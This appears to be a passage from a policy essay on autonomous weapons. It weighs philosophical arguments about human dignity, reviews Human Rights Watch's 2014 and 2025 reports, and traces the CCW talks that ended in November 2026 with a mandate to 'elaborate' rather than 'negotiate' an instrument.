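Whether killing by machine violates dignity depends largely on what "dignity" means. The best-known critic of the dignity argument is the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, Birnbacher (2016) describes dignity as an open concept that allows even fierce adversaries "to speak with one voice". That makes it useful in diplomacy, but people who agree that a weapon violates dignity may not agree on why. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, gives the fullest account of Birnbacher's objections. Birnbacher complained that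 campaigners use the word to express an emotional reaction, or as a name for morality in general. For him, dignity belongs to individuals and implies a short list of basic rights, such as freedom from severe humiliation and from being used merely as a means to other people's ends. Autonomous weapons could violate some of these rights by keeping civilians in constant dread, but so could remotely piloted drones.

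Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban, largely agreed. She concluded that the weapons violate dignity in several senses, but that other weapons do too, so campaigners should not rely on dignity alone. She found the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters or understand what people are doing more convincing.

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, recommend the opposite strategy, "Put Human Dignity First". They point out that if campaigners object to autonomous weapons because the weapons cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, weapons that can do so become acceptable. Progress in AI since 2019 has strengthened their case, because each improvement in machine perception weakens Sharkey's preferred argument but not an argument about who should decide whether to kill.

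Lim (2019) warns in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that simply asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, and that critics need independent evidence. The best support may come from cases outside war where people already care about how a decision is made. If a judge convicted a guilty man by tossing a coin, the verdict would be correct, but the man would still have a grievance because nobody had considered his case. If so, the way a decision is made can wrong a person, and replying that the victim is dead either way is not enough to answer the dignity objection.

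The example also shows that the argument is strongest in policing. Under the rules for policing, the man in the car park is entitled to have someone consider his case, just as a defendant is. An enemy soldier has no such entitlement, because he is a lawful target simply for belonging to the other side. To extend the argument to him, critics have to show that he has a moral right to a human decision, even though the law of war has never clearly given him a legal one.

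Philosophers still disagree about whether killing by machine violates dignity. In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) tries to base the objection more firmly on the fact that the killer is not conscious and the victim is. This version does not require showing that machines cannot reason about the value of life, which AI systems can now discuss fluently, but it would not apply to a machine that became conscious. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow finds the theoretical case that these weapons are "evil in themselves" weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to justify prohibiting them.

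## What part did the report play in the campaign for a ban?

Human Rights Watch timed *Shaking the Foundations* for the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. Its *Keep 'Killer Robots' Out of Policing* (2014) sets out the organisation's plans for the week. Steve Goose, the head of its arms division, was to brief UN journalists on the day of publication. On 13 May the organisation would address the opening session, and Docherty would speak at a lunchtime event run by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The report came with a 27-page companion paper, *12 Key Arguments*, which is listed on the campaign's page about Human Rights Watch's work.

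Human Rights Watch both published the report and coordinated the campaign. Docherty's human rights analysis gave new reasons for a ban that the organisation was already demanding. The analysis is a work of advocacy, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Heyns also spoke to the same meeting about human rights law, so delegates did not depend on Docherty for the argument. According to Human Rights Watch, states at CCW meetings have since acknowledged that human rights law applies and worried that the weapons may violate it. But they have spent most of their time on humanitarian law.

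### Did the report influence the UN's human rights experts?

UN experts came to agree with much of Docherty's case over the next six years. In August 2014 Heyns reported to the General Assembly on unmanned weapons in law enforcement, including autonomous ones. In 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, published recommendations on policing protests. They called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that need no meaningful human control.

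The Human Rights Committee then addressed the weapons in two general comments, which do not bind states as a treaty does but carry weight as interpretations of the ICCPR. In General Comment 36 (2019), on the right to life, it expressed concern about weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" and wrote that states should not develop or operate them "either in times of war or in times of peace" unless their use has been shown to conform with that right. In General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, it wrote that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly.

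These texts are consistent with Docherty's argument, but that is weak evidence that she influenced them. General Comment 36 is closer to Heyns's position than to hers, because it does not call for a ban. Heyns led the drafting of General Comment 37 as a member of the Committee. Its phrase "without meaningful human intervention" matches Docherty's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, but by 2020 diplomats and campaigners had been using similar language for years.

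On protests, the UN experts were ahead of Human Rights Watch, which first gave peaceful assembly its own chapter in 2025. Docherty's detailed account of the policing argument may have made it easier for others to use. But Heyns held the UN posts and could have included the argument in these documents without her report.

### The 2025 report and a different kind of treaty

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published the successor, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, on 28 April 2025, again choosing the date deliberately. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) announced that Docherty, the lead author, would present the report two weeks later in New York, alongside the General Assembly's first meeting on the weapons. The new report is 61 pages, more than twice as long as the 2014 one, and adds peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy to the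 three subjects covered in 2014.

The argument about discrimination is that developers' biases can enter a weapon through its programming or training data. An operator who cannot see why the system recommended a target may be unable to correct the mistake. Human Rights Watch considers the effects on people of colour, men and women, and people with disabilities. A police robot might, for instance, treat a deaf man's failure to drop a knife as defiance. Human officers make that mistake too, and testers can measure a machine's errors for each group before deployment. The argument therefore supports requiring rigorous tests more clearly than a ban.

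On privacy, Human Rights Watch argues that developing, training and using these systems would probably require mass surveillance, which is neither necessary nor proportionate. Whether it would depends on the weapon. A robot that searches a city for one suspect may need data about everyone who lives there, but a drone that looks for tanks does not. Unlike the dignity objection, both new arguments rest on predictions about how people will build the weapons, and better engineering could answer them.

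Human Rights Watch has made a bigger change to the treaty it wants. In 2014 it asked for a single outright ban on fully autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty covering the broader class of autonomous weapons systems, in policing as well as war. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban systems that by their nature operate without such control and systems that target people. They would regulate all other autonomous weapons systems, so a missile-defence gun, for example, could stay in service under human control.

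The 2025 proposal maintains the 2014 demand. Weapons without meaningful human control would still be illegal, and the ban on targeting people would apply even where a human kept some control. That ban would cover the drones that reportedly hunted Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, but not the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was aiming at a propane tank. However, Human Rights Watch now counts an operator's ability to intervene as one component of meaningful control. Nobody could have intervened in the Zaporizhzhia strike, so its status is clearer under the 2025 proposal than under the 2014 definition.

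### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Both the convention and the group decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In 2023 states told the group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

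Supporters of new rules also turned to the General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority. It passed a resolution on the weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023. In December 2024 it passed another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions; Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States and Israel had joined the opponents.

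The totals are a poor measure of whether support has grown, because the resolutions had different aims. The 2024 resolution set up the meeting in New York, while the 2026 one called on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". That wording does not commit a state to a treaty, since an instrument can be voluntary. Only about 100 countries backed binding rules at the CCW conference in November, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

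More states became willing to negotiate inside the CCW. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that in September 2025, 42 states were ready to begin negotiations based on the experts' draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, with important paragraphs deleted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also said that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks, but that it was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

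CCW members had to decide what to do with it at a conference in Geneva that opened on 16 November. A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), compares the main proposals with the outcome:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
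| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol, binding on states that join it | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week. He says supporters gave ground on the last night. They reduced the "protocol" to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", then dropped the reference to binding elements. At about two in the morning they were still offering to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead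 of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The conference ended on Saturday 21 November. The experts must now write the instrument by consensus and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet twice in 2027, starting on 1 March, and report in 2028.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the deal a significant achievement. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026), and Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Before the conference, the coalition had urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". By that standard the campaign lost, but there was some progress, because the experts had previously been collecting elements for an instrument and must now write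 one. The decision also gives Russia and the United States another chance to block a treaty in 2028.

### Why some states resist binding rules

The United States gave its reasons in a working paper dated 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It argued that states could revise a voluntary document more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

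Russia's position is similar. In September its delegate told a preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He thought the weapons could make war less harmful. He accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

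The American argument about flexibility has some merit. Human Rights Watch's own proposal changed a good deal between 2014 and 2025, and a treaty drafted in 2014 might have suited today's weapons poorly. But the group's newer proposal partly addresses this problem, because a general duty to control the use of force does not depend on any particular technology. States can also amend a treaty, though seldom quickly.

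The claim that existing law is enough is weaker. Everyone at the CCW accepts that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but states disagree about what it prohibits. The ICRC said that the experts had restated general principles without agreeing on specific bans. It said that a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but did not reach the final text. If each state may also choose its own form of human control, a government could say that its operators controlled the Zaporizhzhia drone by programming its destination, and the requirement for human control would have little effect.

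The possible benefit to civilians is a reason to regulate carefully, but it doesn't necessarily justify avoiding binding rules. A treaty could prohibit unpredictable weapons and still allow a missile that steers away from a school. The American argument is stronger against a ban on targeting people, because such a ban would prohibit a weapon even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Other governments have taken positions between the two camps. Britain values the CCW because it grounds the discussion in humanitarian law. China supports developing rules there by consensus, but abstained in the October vote. Japan said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons with no human involvement. It wanted effective rules rather than binding ones, with the participation of countries that have advanced technology.

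Japan's concern is the hardest for campaigners to answer, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. If Russia, China and North Korea stayed out, Japan would give up weapons its neighbours kept. States that wanted to ban antipersonnel mines accepted a similar risk in 1997, when they wrote a treaty outside the CCW without the United States, Russia or China. Most states joined, but in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia.

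### Would the rules reach the police?

The experts' drafts offer little protection to the man in the car park. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) does not contain the words "human rights". Its rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters, on proportionality in attack and on legal reviews of new weapons all come from humanitarian law. It defines the weapons "within the scope of the application of the CCW", a phrase left in square brackets because states had not agreed on the wording.

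That draft left room for human rights law in one place, where it called for human judgment and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Docherty welcomed similar wording in a Human Rights Watch statement on 1 September 2026, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), because it recognised that other branches of law were relevant.

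After the experts adopted their report, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the requirement more narrowly, as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That wording does not exclude human rights law in war, but it would not help anyone the police confront in peacetime.

The November mandate also focuses on humanitarian law. The experts are to specify how that law applies to autonomous weapons, how states should implement it, and whether it needs further development. Thöni told reporters that the work should establish which weapons "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate.

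The CCW is a poor place to write rules for the police. Members amended its first article in 2001 to cover civil wars but excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. But the amended article also allows later protocols to set their own scope, so a protocol on autonomous weapons could cover policing if every member agreed, including Russia and the United States.

A protocol limited to war might still restrict police weapons indirectly. Under the December draft, states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, which would keep those weapons from the police as well as the army. The protocol would not stop a police force from buying a robot that was lawful on a battlefield but unable to judge whether a man with a knife meant to use it. The ICCPR would still prohibit arbitrary killing, but no treaty would specifically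 forbid the police to use such a robot.

In her September statement, Docherty said that the text should refer to human rights law and prohibit systems that target people, but that these changes "can wait for negotiations". Postponing them was reasonable while negotiations seemed close, because an argument over policing could have lost the campaign votes it needed. States then refused to open negotiations, so she did not get the changes either.

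Human Rights Watch had already asked in 2025 for talks in a forum where states decide by vote. The News International reports that some observers and former military officials also think states should prepare to leave the CCW framework. Governments that left could negotiate rules that cover police use from the start, but they would probably have to do so without the United States and Russia.
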